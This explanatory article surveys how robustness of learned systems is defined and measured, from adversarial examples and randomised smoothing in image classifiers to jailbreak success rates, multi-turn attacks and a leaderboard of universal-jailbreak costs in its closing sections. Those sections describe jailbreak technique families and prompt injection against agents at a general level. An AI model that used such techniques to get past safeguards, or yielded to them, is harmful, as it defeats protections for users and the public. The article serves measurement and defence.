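# Degrees of robustness in learned systems, and how much robustness safe deployment needs

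## What robustness means, and why it is often treated as yes or no

In machine learning, robustness is a learned system's ability to keep meeting its requirements when its inputs or surroundings change. The change may happen by chance, as when fog dims a road sign, or because someone is trying to make the system fail. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into categories; language models, which produce text; and agents, which take actions, often over many steps.

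Researchers define robustness in several ways. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, note that three of the field's most influential textbooks do not list the word in their indexes. Some definitions are absolute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes robustness as a guarantee that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. The handbook entry *Robustness* instead treats it as a matter of degree, defining it as how reliably and accurately a system functions under harsh conditions. The EU's AI Act requires robustness but, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), leaves unclear what a developer has to demonstrate and how. The choice of definition matters whenever people must decide what to do about a model with a known flaw, as in the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.

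### A claim in three parts

A claim that a system is robust is incomplete unless it specifies a requirement, a set of changes under which the system must meet it, and a tolerance for failure. For a model that grades photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease, the requirement might be to grade as accurately as a specialist, the changes might be all the lighting conditions in a country's clinics, and the tolerance might be a loss of two percentage points of accuracy. Others can then check the claim or dispute any part of it.

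Freiesleben and Grote write much the same structure as a formula:

for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here T is what should stay stable (the accuracy of the grading), M is the condition that varies (the light), and D is the set of values of M that the claim covers. The expression do(M = m) means setting M to the value m. The function d measures how far T moves as a result, and α is the tolerance. If T moves by more than α for even one value in D, the claim is false.

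A tolerance can also limit the share of changes that cause a failure, rather than the size of each failure. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that checks whether a property holds for a chosen share of all the inputs in a given space. If the tolerance is zero, no change in the set may cause a failure, which is called worst-case robustness. A tolerance above zero allows failures on up to that share of the changes, which is called probabilistic robustness. Either way, the answer is yes or no. Freiesleben and Grote argue that few applications need perfect stability and that the right tolerance depends on the use. They would accept much less error in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

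Robustness becomes a matter of degree when we measure part of a robustness claim instead of fixing it in advance. We can measure how large the set of changes can grow before the system fails, what share of the changes cause a failure, how bad the worst failure is, and how many attempts or how much time, skill or money an attacker needs to cause a failure. For image classifiers, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) covers questions about size, severity and probability alongside the yes-or-no question of whether any input within a given distance fools the classifier. Two systems that both fail the yes-or-no test can differ widely on the other measures.

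### The changes a system may face

Unintended changes usually take the form of a distribution shift, a difference between the data or situations in a system's training and those it encounters in use. Freiesleben and Grote describe a retinal grading model that had matched certified ophthalmologists during training but, in a field study in Thailand, could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Developers rarely foresee every shift, so they test with artificial substitutes. For example, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe a patch of white pixels added to a picture of a traffic sign to imitate snow.

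An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, shows a stop sign that a sign-recognition model classifies as a speed limit sign because of small stickers in carefully chosen places.

For language models, the usual worry is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A model that refuses a request for dangerous instructions may comply when the same request is part of a science-fiction story, which is one of eight techniques that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They note that a single success proves that a weakness exists, but does not show how consistently the technique works or how much effort it takes.

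A threat model states which changes or attackers a system has to withstand. The makers of a self-driving car might plan for people who can put stickers on a road sign but cannot access the car's software. A successful attack by someone who rewrites the software would not refute their claim that the car is robust, because the threat model excludes such attackers.

### Reliability and safety

Robustness belongs with reliability, which concerns how often a system fails. Safety concerns whether failures cause harm, and making a system more reliable does not always make it safer. *Safety* uses safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it bursts, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets high prevents the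 explosion even if the walls are thin.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI and notes that many technologies work safely with parts that are not perfectly reliable. Accidents can also happen when no component has failed, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) attributes them to how the parts of a system, including people, interact and depend on one another.

The harm a language model can do when it is attacked depends on where it is used. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. In a chat program, the attack may produce misleading text. In an agent with access to tools, the same attack can cause the model to run code without permission or leak private data. A model that falls for one in a thousand such attacks is equally reliable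 in both settings but far more dangerous as an agent. In *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD asks that AI systems pose no unreasonable safety or security risks. Whether a risk is unreasonable presumably depends on the harm as well as the failure rate.

### The case for a yes-or-no answer

Much of the yes-or-no view comes from formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program does what it should. A proof covers every input in a region, whereas a test checks one input at a time, so the claim to be proved has the form "for all inputs x in the set X, the output has property ψ". Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verification software looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. The software proves the claim if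 it establishes that no counterexample exists, and refutes the claim if it finds even one among billions of inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) accordingly classes a network as not robust as soon as a single such input is found.

A network either has a counterexample to robustness or does not, but people may be unable to find out which. Finding a counterexample is much easier than proving that none exists. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. This means no known method avoids exponentially long computation in the hardest cases. Faster methods rely on approximation and sometimes return "unknown". A failed search for attacks tells testers even less. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) observes that nobody knows whether a later search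 will succeed.

Security offers a different argument for treating robustness as yes or no. An average over inputs assumes that they arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses what to send and needs only one input that makes the system fail. Once someone has found that input, others can copy it with almost no effort. This is a good argument about attackers who can find such an input, but it leaves out how long the search takes. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls the attacker's best case one valid threat model among others, and adds that a defender also wants to know how many different prompts get through across all the variants an attacker might try.

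The yes-or-no standard can be impossible to meet when it applies to every possible input at once. Hornischer (2026) proves this in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. Suppose that whenever a classifier of handwritten digits classifies an image as a 2, it must also classify every realistic image within a fixed distance ε as a 2. A 2 can be changed gradually into a 7 in steps smaller than ε, so that each image along the way still looks like something a person might have written. If the classifier classifies the first image as a 2, it must do the same for the next one, and so on until it classifies the 7 as a 2. A classifier that follows this rule everywhere therefore classifies either every image as a 2 or none.

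The proof needs such a chain of small steps, which may not exist where wide gaps separate the categories. Verification also tends to avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. It usually concerns local robustness, the model's behaviour within a fixed distance of one given input, so the model can still change its answer elsewhere. Hornischer considers letting ε vary from input to input but judges this too weak. Typical neural networks would pass regardless of their training, because ε may shrink to almost nothing near the boundary between two categories. Hornischer sees more promise in a probabilistic rule that requires most nearby inputs to get the same answer, though the rule still needs work.

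Some verification researchers had already moved beyond yes-or-no answers. Meel (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, asked how many inputs violate a property rather than whether any do. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) remarks that a few counterexamples seem acceptable in a neural network, although conventional verification requires a program to work correctly on all inputs.

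### One filter, three descriptions

In an invented example, a filter is meant to block one forbidden request to a language model, and testers write 10,000 rewordings of that request. The filter blocks 9,997 of them and lets 3 through.

By a worst-case standard the filter fails, since the tolerance is zero and three rewordings get past it. Measured by share, it stops 99.97% of rewordings that someone picks at random. It would pass with a tolerance of one in a thousand and fail with a tolerance of one in ten thousand. An attacker who keeps drawing rewordings at random cares about something else, the chance of at least one success in k tries. Each try fails with probability 0.9997, so k independent tries all fail with probability 0.9997^k, and the attacker succeeds with probability

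1 − (1 − 0.0003)^k

This comes to about 26% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 10,000. All three descriptions are true of the same filter.

Suppose that the developers now close two of the three holes. The worst-case verdict does not change, but the attacker's prospects do:

| Random tries | Chance of success with 3 holes | Chance of success with 1 hole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
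| 1,000 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 63% |

Fixing the last weakness would reduce the chance of failure to zero for these 10,000 rewordings, but the claim would not cover a rewording that the testers never thought of. A filter that blocked every message would also pass the worst-case test, but it would be useless. The requirement therefore also has to cover false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

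Nguyen and colleagues give the general formula for the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on one try and K is the number of tries. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success reaches about 60% after 90 tries. The formula assumes that tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true of real attacks. An attacker who never repeats a rewording does slightly better against the filter with three holes, with a 27% chance of success after 1,000 tries and certain success by try 9,998. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer tries, and one who has copied a working rewording from somebody else needs only one.

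An attacker can sometimes succeed by repeating a request without rewording it. Nguyen and colleagues sent fifty harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small, older language model from Meta. With one response per request, they found no successes under any of their three methods of judging answers. They then collected 100 responses to each request, with the model's randomness at a common default setting. Half of the requests now had at least one success under the method that checks for specific and convincing answers. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the point, so the true figure is uncertain. If every request had the same chance of success per try, a result of one half after 100 tries would correspond to about 0.7% per try. At that rate, a test with one try for each of the fifty requests would find no successes about 70% of the time.

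## Measuring robustness in classifiers: how large a change, and how many changes, cause failure

Testers can measure robustness more finely in an image classifier than in a chatbot, because they can express any change to an image as a distance. A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten categories, uses 3,072 numbers per image. ImageNet, a harder set with 1,000 categories, typically uses 150,528. Researchers usually measure the size of a change δ by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, or its ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number).

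### Accuracy as the change grows

One measure is accuracy under the worst change of a given size ε:

A(ε) = share of test images x for which h(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here h is the classifier and y is the correct label. For a single image and a single ε, the classifier is either robust or not. The degree of robustness is the fraction of images on which it is robust, measured as ε grows. This fraction equals ordinary accuracy when ε is zero and never rises as ε increases.

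Nobody can compute this curve exactly for a large network. Even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10^200 neighbours, according to *Get Global Guarantees*. Attacks give only an upper bound on A(ε) because they can miss changes that cause failure, and proofs give only a lower bound because verification software sometimes returns no answer. These bounds are often far apart. Attack scores can also rank models in the wrong order, especially if developers trained one of the models against the attack that testers use.

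A common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls it back whenever the change exceeds ε. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. The attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 94.4% to 1.3%. They also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. A network trained on PGD attacks scored 84.4% on clean images and 47.1% under attack, where the best of five variants reached 50.0%.

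*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) used one of the same variants to train ResNet-18, a fairly small network. The network's accuracy was 51.3% against PGD and 47.0% against a second attack, so the PGD result overestimated worst-case accuracy by at least four points. Both papers aimed to compare training methods, not to set a record.

### A guaranteed radius from random noise

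Randomised smoothing can guarantee part of the curve for networks too large for conventional verification. Earlier researchers had proposed the method with looser guarantees, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the first tight one. The method builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it and adds Gaussian noise to each, shifting every number in the copy by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It then runs f on all the copies and returns the most frequent answer.

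Suppose f gives its most frequent answer on a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter g's answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, the radius grows to 1.16. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

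The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much f's answers can change. Cohen and colleagues found the worst possible f that matches the observed p_A. Its boundary between classes is a plane perpendicular to δ. With two classes, this f still gives the original answer on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the moved cloud, where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The share stays above one half, so g's answer stays the same, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). They also proved that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

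Smoothing therefore turns a measured failure rate into a worst-case guarantee. Testers count how often the original classifier f fails when random noise is added to an input, and the theorem converts that count into a distance within which no attack on the smoothed classifier g can succeed. The guarantee covers only g, so f may remain easy to fool.

On ImageNet, the share of images that g classified correctly with a guarantee fell steadily as the radius grew. Each figure uses the best noise level for its radius:

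| Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Correct with guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1.0 | 37% |
| 2.0 | 19% |
| 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. Ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. A classifier with little noise does better at small radii and one with more noise does better at large radii, so which is more robust depends on the size of change the user cares about.

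The guarantee also has statistical limits, because p_A can only be estimated. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the estimate supports a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Beyond that radius, the guaranteed accuracy is zero however robust the network is. In practice, g also abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker may be able to force a close vote with a change just inside the guaranteed radius.

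### Counting failures instead of forbidding them

When nobody is attacking, a user may care more about how many changes cause a failure than about whether any does. According to Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, the formal version of this idea goes back to Webb and colleagues, who in 2018 proposed measuring the probability that a random perturbation fools a classifier. Robey and colleagues write the tolerance as ρ. A classifier h is probabilistically robust at an image x with label y if

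P[h(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ

where δ is a random change from a stated distribution, such as one in which all changes up to a given size are equally likely. The share of test images that meet this condition gives a score for the whole classifier.

Training a network directly on this rule is difficult because of the sharp cut-off at ρ. Robey and colleagues instead minimised the average error over the worst share ρ of random changes, a quantity that investors use under the name conditional value at risk. They compared the result with other kinds of training, again with changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

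| Training | Clean images | Under PGD attack | Robust at ρ = 0.1 | Robust at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 86.35% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial, using PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 83.18% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial, best variant (DALE) | 84.83% | 50.02% | 83.77% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 91.45% | 88.55% |

The new method kept nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy and, at the 1% tolerance, beat the best alternative by 5.65 points. (The paper's text gives the lead as more than six.) It offered no protection against an attacker, scoring even lower than the ordinary network. Its lead at the 1% tolerance shrank to 1.8 points on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and to 0.2 points on the handwritten digits of MNIST. On MNIST it scored 26% under attack, while adversarial training reached about 94%. A developer choosing between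 these networks needs to know whether changes to the inputs will be random or chosen by an attacker.

More recently, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir sought a compromise by training networks on attacked images but giving less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 resisted 80.6% of random perturbations at the largest scale they tested, compared with 77.0% for ordinary adversarial training and 78.2% for a 2025 method with the same aim. (These figures evidently exclude images the network gets wrong before any perturbation, because at smaller scales they exceed its accuracy on clean images.) Its accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%, a loss of more than a quarter of its worst-case accuracy, though Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call the decrease nominal. On CIFAR-100, a similar test set with 100 categories, a larger network's resistance to random perturbations rose from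 59.0% to 67.1%, while its accuracy under attack fell from 24.0% to 17.3%.

The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of ρ. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, pointed out that some nearby inputs hardly ever occur, so failures on them may be acceptable if nobody is acting maliciously. Their definition draws pairs of inputs from the distribution that the network will meet in use:

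P[‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ] ≥ 1 − ε

In this formula, δ is the greatest distance between the two inputs, ε is the tolerance, and k limits how fast the network's output may change as its input changes. This property covers the whole range of likely inputs, unlike local robustness. Testers rarely know the true distribution, so Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard one. They proposed an algorithm for checking the property but reported no experiments.

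Considering only changes within a small pixel distance also excludes many ordinary ones. A car's camera may shake on a bumpy road and produce a rotated or blurred picture that differs from the original at almost every pixel, though a person would recognise both. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, extended probabilistic robustness to rotation, blur and colour shifts. They consider it too strict to require zero failures, and draw a comparison with wireless networks, whose users tolerate an occasional lost message.

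*PRoA* estimates the failure rate by random sampling and bounds the estimate's error with an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality. By the standard inequality, about 26,500 randomly altered copies of an image are enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the network's internal structure. The adaptive version lets testers stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

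*Get Global Guarantees* objects that no finite sample can verify a limit on the failure rate with certainty. A tester can only claim that the rate is probably below ρ, so the definition needs a confidence level as well as a justification for ρ. The objection is correct, but the worst-case measure is no easier to verify for a large network, and a tester can at least calculate the uncertainty of a random sample, while no such formula exists for the uncertainty that remains after a failed attack.

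Robey and colleagues also claim that a learner needs fewer training examples to reach probabilistic robustness than worst-case robustness. In their list of contributions, they describe the number needed for probabilistic robustness as the same as for ordinary learning. But they prove only that, for any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is at least one family of classifiers for which the number of examples stays constant when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀, and grows with log(1/ρ₀) when ρ is zero.

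*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that relaxing the worst-case rule can make learning easier, but that allowing a small positive tolerance ρ is not always enough by itself. Some families of classifiers are simple enough for ordinary learning, yet no number of examples guarantees that a learner that must choose from the family will come close to its best member at tolerance ρ. The difficulty disappears if the learner is compared with the best member at a slightly stricter tolerance. For instance, a learner with a 1% tolerance might have to match only the best classifier at 0.9%.

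### How errors can be both rare and near

For most images, the probabilistically robust network in the table gives the right answer on at least 99% of random changes, yet an attacker limited to changes of the same size almost always succeeds. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain this with the geometry of high-dimensional spaces in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

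In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any plane through its centre. A plane that cuts off 1% of the surface must therefore pass very near the centre. If a clean image is at the centre, its noisy copies are on the surface and the classifier's errors are on the far side of the plane, then only 1% of the noisy copies are errors, but a short step straight towards the plane reaches one. With noise of scale 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, the noisy copies lie about 5.54 away from the original and the nearest error only 0.23 away. An attacker can take that short step, while random noise spreads its movement over 3,072 dimensions and moves the image very little towards the plane.

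A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends the argument to classifiers with boundaries of any shape. If Gaussian noise of scale σ around an image causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as the theorem allows, and other shapes can only bring them closer. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of the noise does. On an image with 150,528 numbers, noise has a length of about 388σ:

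| Error rate in noise | At least half of noisy copies have an error within | As a share of typical noise length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 1.5% |

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the bound by a factor of only about 2.6. A distance of 20σ is still only about a twentieth of the typical noise length, but for most noisy copies to be at least that far from an error, the error rate would have to fall below 1 in 10^88, which is too low for any amount of random testing to confirm.

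The bound applies to noisy copies of an image. A clean photograph is not a typical noisy copy, so it could lie far from any error without contradicting the theorem. The evidence for clean images is experimental. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean original. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary would predict. In one example, the network classified one in a thousand noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted as an error, an attack found one at a distance of only 0.024.

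Adversarial training moved errors further from clean images than the flat-boundary formula predicts. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes better but was no better at classifying noisy images, so errors can move further from clean images without becoming less frequent under noise.

The expression in the theorem is the same one that gives the guaranteed radius in randomised smoothing with two classes, because −Φ⁻¹(μ) equals Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). In smoothing, it is a lower bound on the distance from the original image to any change in g's answer, whereas for Ford and colleagues it is an upper bound on the median distance from f's noisy inputs to an error. Smoothing can give a guarantee without contradicting the theorem because g returns f's most common answer over the whole cloud, so the rare errors that an attacker would exploit in f don't determine g's answer.

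The link between noise and attacks also gives testers a check that takes little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they hid the gradients that attack programs rely on. None improved accuracy on images with random noise. Testing on a few thousand noisy images would have raised doubts about these defences that the original attacks did not.

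### Natural shifts and whether gains carry over

Natural shifts do not come with a distance. A hospital's new scanner may alter contrast, grain and framing all at once, and better classifiers tend to do better on the new images anyway. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore separates robustness from general skill. It fits a curve β that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on standard ones, using models that received no special treatment for robustness. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

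effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on standard images)

Suppose a model scores 80% on standard images and 65% on shifted ones, as the curve predicts. A new training method changes these scores to 70% and 60%. If the curve predicts 52% on shifted images for a model with 70% standard accuracy, the new model has an effective robustness of 8 points, yet it makes more mistakes than the old one on both kinds of images. To catch such cases, the paper adds relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a training method causes, which here is minus 5 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures. Few of the 204 models tested did, and none had large values of both.

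CSET describes a broader comparison that it funded and that a Stanford laboratory carried out. The researchers tested more than 500 models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite pictures. They scored each model on five things:

- accuracy on data like its training data
- accuracy on slightly different data
- ability to recognise unfamiliar data
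- how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy
- resistance to attack

Almost every change to training improved only one of the five scores. For instance, adding edited copies of images to the training data affected accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve recognition of unfamiliar data or the match between confidence and accuracy.

Pre-training was the main exception. Models first trained on a loosely related task with other data improved on all the robustness scores, though they were slightly less accurate on familiar data. Their combined score was more than 10% higher than that of models trained from scratch. CSET concludes that regulators should not rely on a single test of reliability, since a model that passes may still fail in ways that nobody measured.

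Gains on one measure can also come with losses on another. Ford and colleagues tested networks on a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. Adversarial training raised the average score on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on the most severe change of contrast fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. JPEG compression that people can hardly see also made a large difference to an ImageNet network they had trained on noisy images. The network classified 57% of very noisy images correctly when the software added the noise directly, but only 10% when the images came from the benchmark's published files, which were compressed.

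### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training and smoothing both lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images, and researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. The answer depends partly on how far apart the categories are. If images from different categories are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives every point the label of the nearest category is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change up to ε. If the categories overlap or touch, as in Hornischer's chain of images leading from a 2 to a 7, no classifier can be both.

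For a simple case in which two categories form overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points, Robey and colleagues compared the lowest error rate a linear classifier can reach under a robustness rule with the lowest it can reach on unchanged inputs. Under the worst-case rule, the gap between the two remains however many dimensions the data have. Under any fixed tolerance ρ above zero, the gap shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

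This is because, in high dimensions, errors can be rare even when they are close to an image. In 3,072 dimensions, a plane only about 4% of the way from the centre of a ball to its surface cuts off just 1% of the volume. A classifier that may fail on 1% of changes therefore needs to keep its boundary only about 0.04ε away from an image, whereas one that must withstand every change needs the full ε. The smaller distance is enough only because the classifier is allowed to fail on that 1%, which contains the changes an attacker would look for.

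Theory and experiment have sometimes seemed to disagree about whether more accurate classifiers can also be more robust. Several theorists have proved for simple artificial data that a classifier with any appreciable error rate must have errors close to most inputs, which suggests that greater accuracy would allow greater robustness. In experiments, however, more robust networks have tended to be less accurate on clean images. Ford and colleagues argue that both can be true, because existing networks may still be far from the theoretical limits. They add that the result depends on which images are used to measure accuracy, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images but raised it on noisy ones.

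Some of the loss may come from a shortage of training data. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images, it classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. More data or better training might narrow that gap, though this result alone does not show by how much.

In experiments by Robey and colleagues, the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training varied widely between test sets. The method that did best under attack on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 9.6 points there but only 0.6 points on SVHN, and PGD training lowered it by 0.2 points on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the best method raised errors from about 6 to 15 per hundred clean images and reduced them from about 99 to 50 per hundred attacked images. If every error did equal harm, that method would reduce total harm once attackers altered more than about 16%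 of the images the classifier receives.

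## Measuring robustness in language models: attempts, time and money

Testers can measure changes to an image as distances, but text has no equivalent measure. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and translating a page into French changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore allow edits that make a harmful request harmless, and rule out rewordings that leave it just as harmful.

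Someone attacking a language model also has little reason to keep a change small. Image tests limit the size of a change so that the altered picture still shows the same thing and a new label must be a mistake. A jailbreak only has to preserve the attacker's purpose, and it can surround the request with any amount of other material. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, sorted 67 jailbreak techniques by function for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Some carry the request, for example by presenting it as a missing part of an invented document. Others add a persona or a false claim of authority, disguise the text with an encoding, or send a follow-up message after the model answers.

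Testers of language models measure robustness by the attempts, messages, hours, money or computation an attacker needs, rather than by the size of the change.

### What a success rate leaves out

The usual measure of a language model's robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its main weakness with two models that are asked for a defamatory article. The first complies immediately, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, but a test that allows five gives the first model 100% and the second 0%.

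The choice of attack matters as much as the budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that retested 12 recent defences whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks. Nasr's team tailored attacks to each defence and got past them more than 90% of the time, which showed that the developers had tested against weak attacks.

A score also depends on how many turns, or messages in one conversation, the attacker gets. In a May 2026 report, Cisco, a maker of network equipment, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18%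 with a single message to 73% over several turns. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and the rates for Anthropic's Claude models rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%. The highest multi-turn rate was 88%, against a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast that answers without reasoning first. Switching reasoning on roughly halved that rate.

More than half of the models had a gap of at least 15 points between the two tests, so a buyer who saw only single-turn scores could easily rank them wrongly. Amazon's three Nova models did better over several turns than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, about 8%. An attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so the multi-turn rate could not have been much lower if Cisco had used the same requests and techniques in both tests. The tests must have differed in more than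 the number of turns. The ranking at the top is uncertain, because if Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had fewer than a hundred, which is probably too few to separate 8% from 11%.

Some developers now report success rates for a range of attacker budgets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a multi-turn jailbreak test in which attackers can probe, adapt and escalate, and plots the model's worst-case success at resisting them against the attacker's budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI regards the results as provisional, and tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in deployment. The similar scores therefore show little change in the model's own resistance, but they don't show whether the complete system became harder to attack.

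### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that measures robustness by what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak, one that an attacker can reuse for most harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. All four are closed models, which people can use only through the developers' services, so the developers can add filters around them.

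Of the 67 techniques, 23 carry the request, 21 strengthen it, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. The team took most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known prompts. The techniques combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, from which the team drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500 using techniques that tend to work in practice.

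Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them for a given model, they tried it on 24 new requests, with the same threshold. They then tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted those that worked on at least three quarters as universal jailbreaks.

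| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost of a find in random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |

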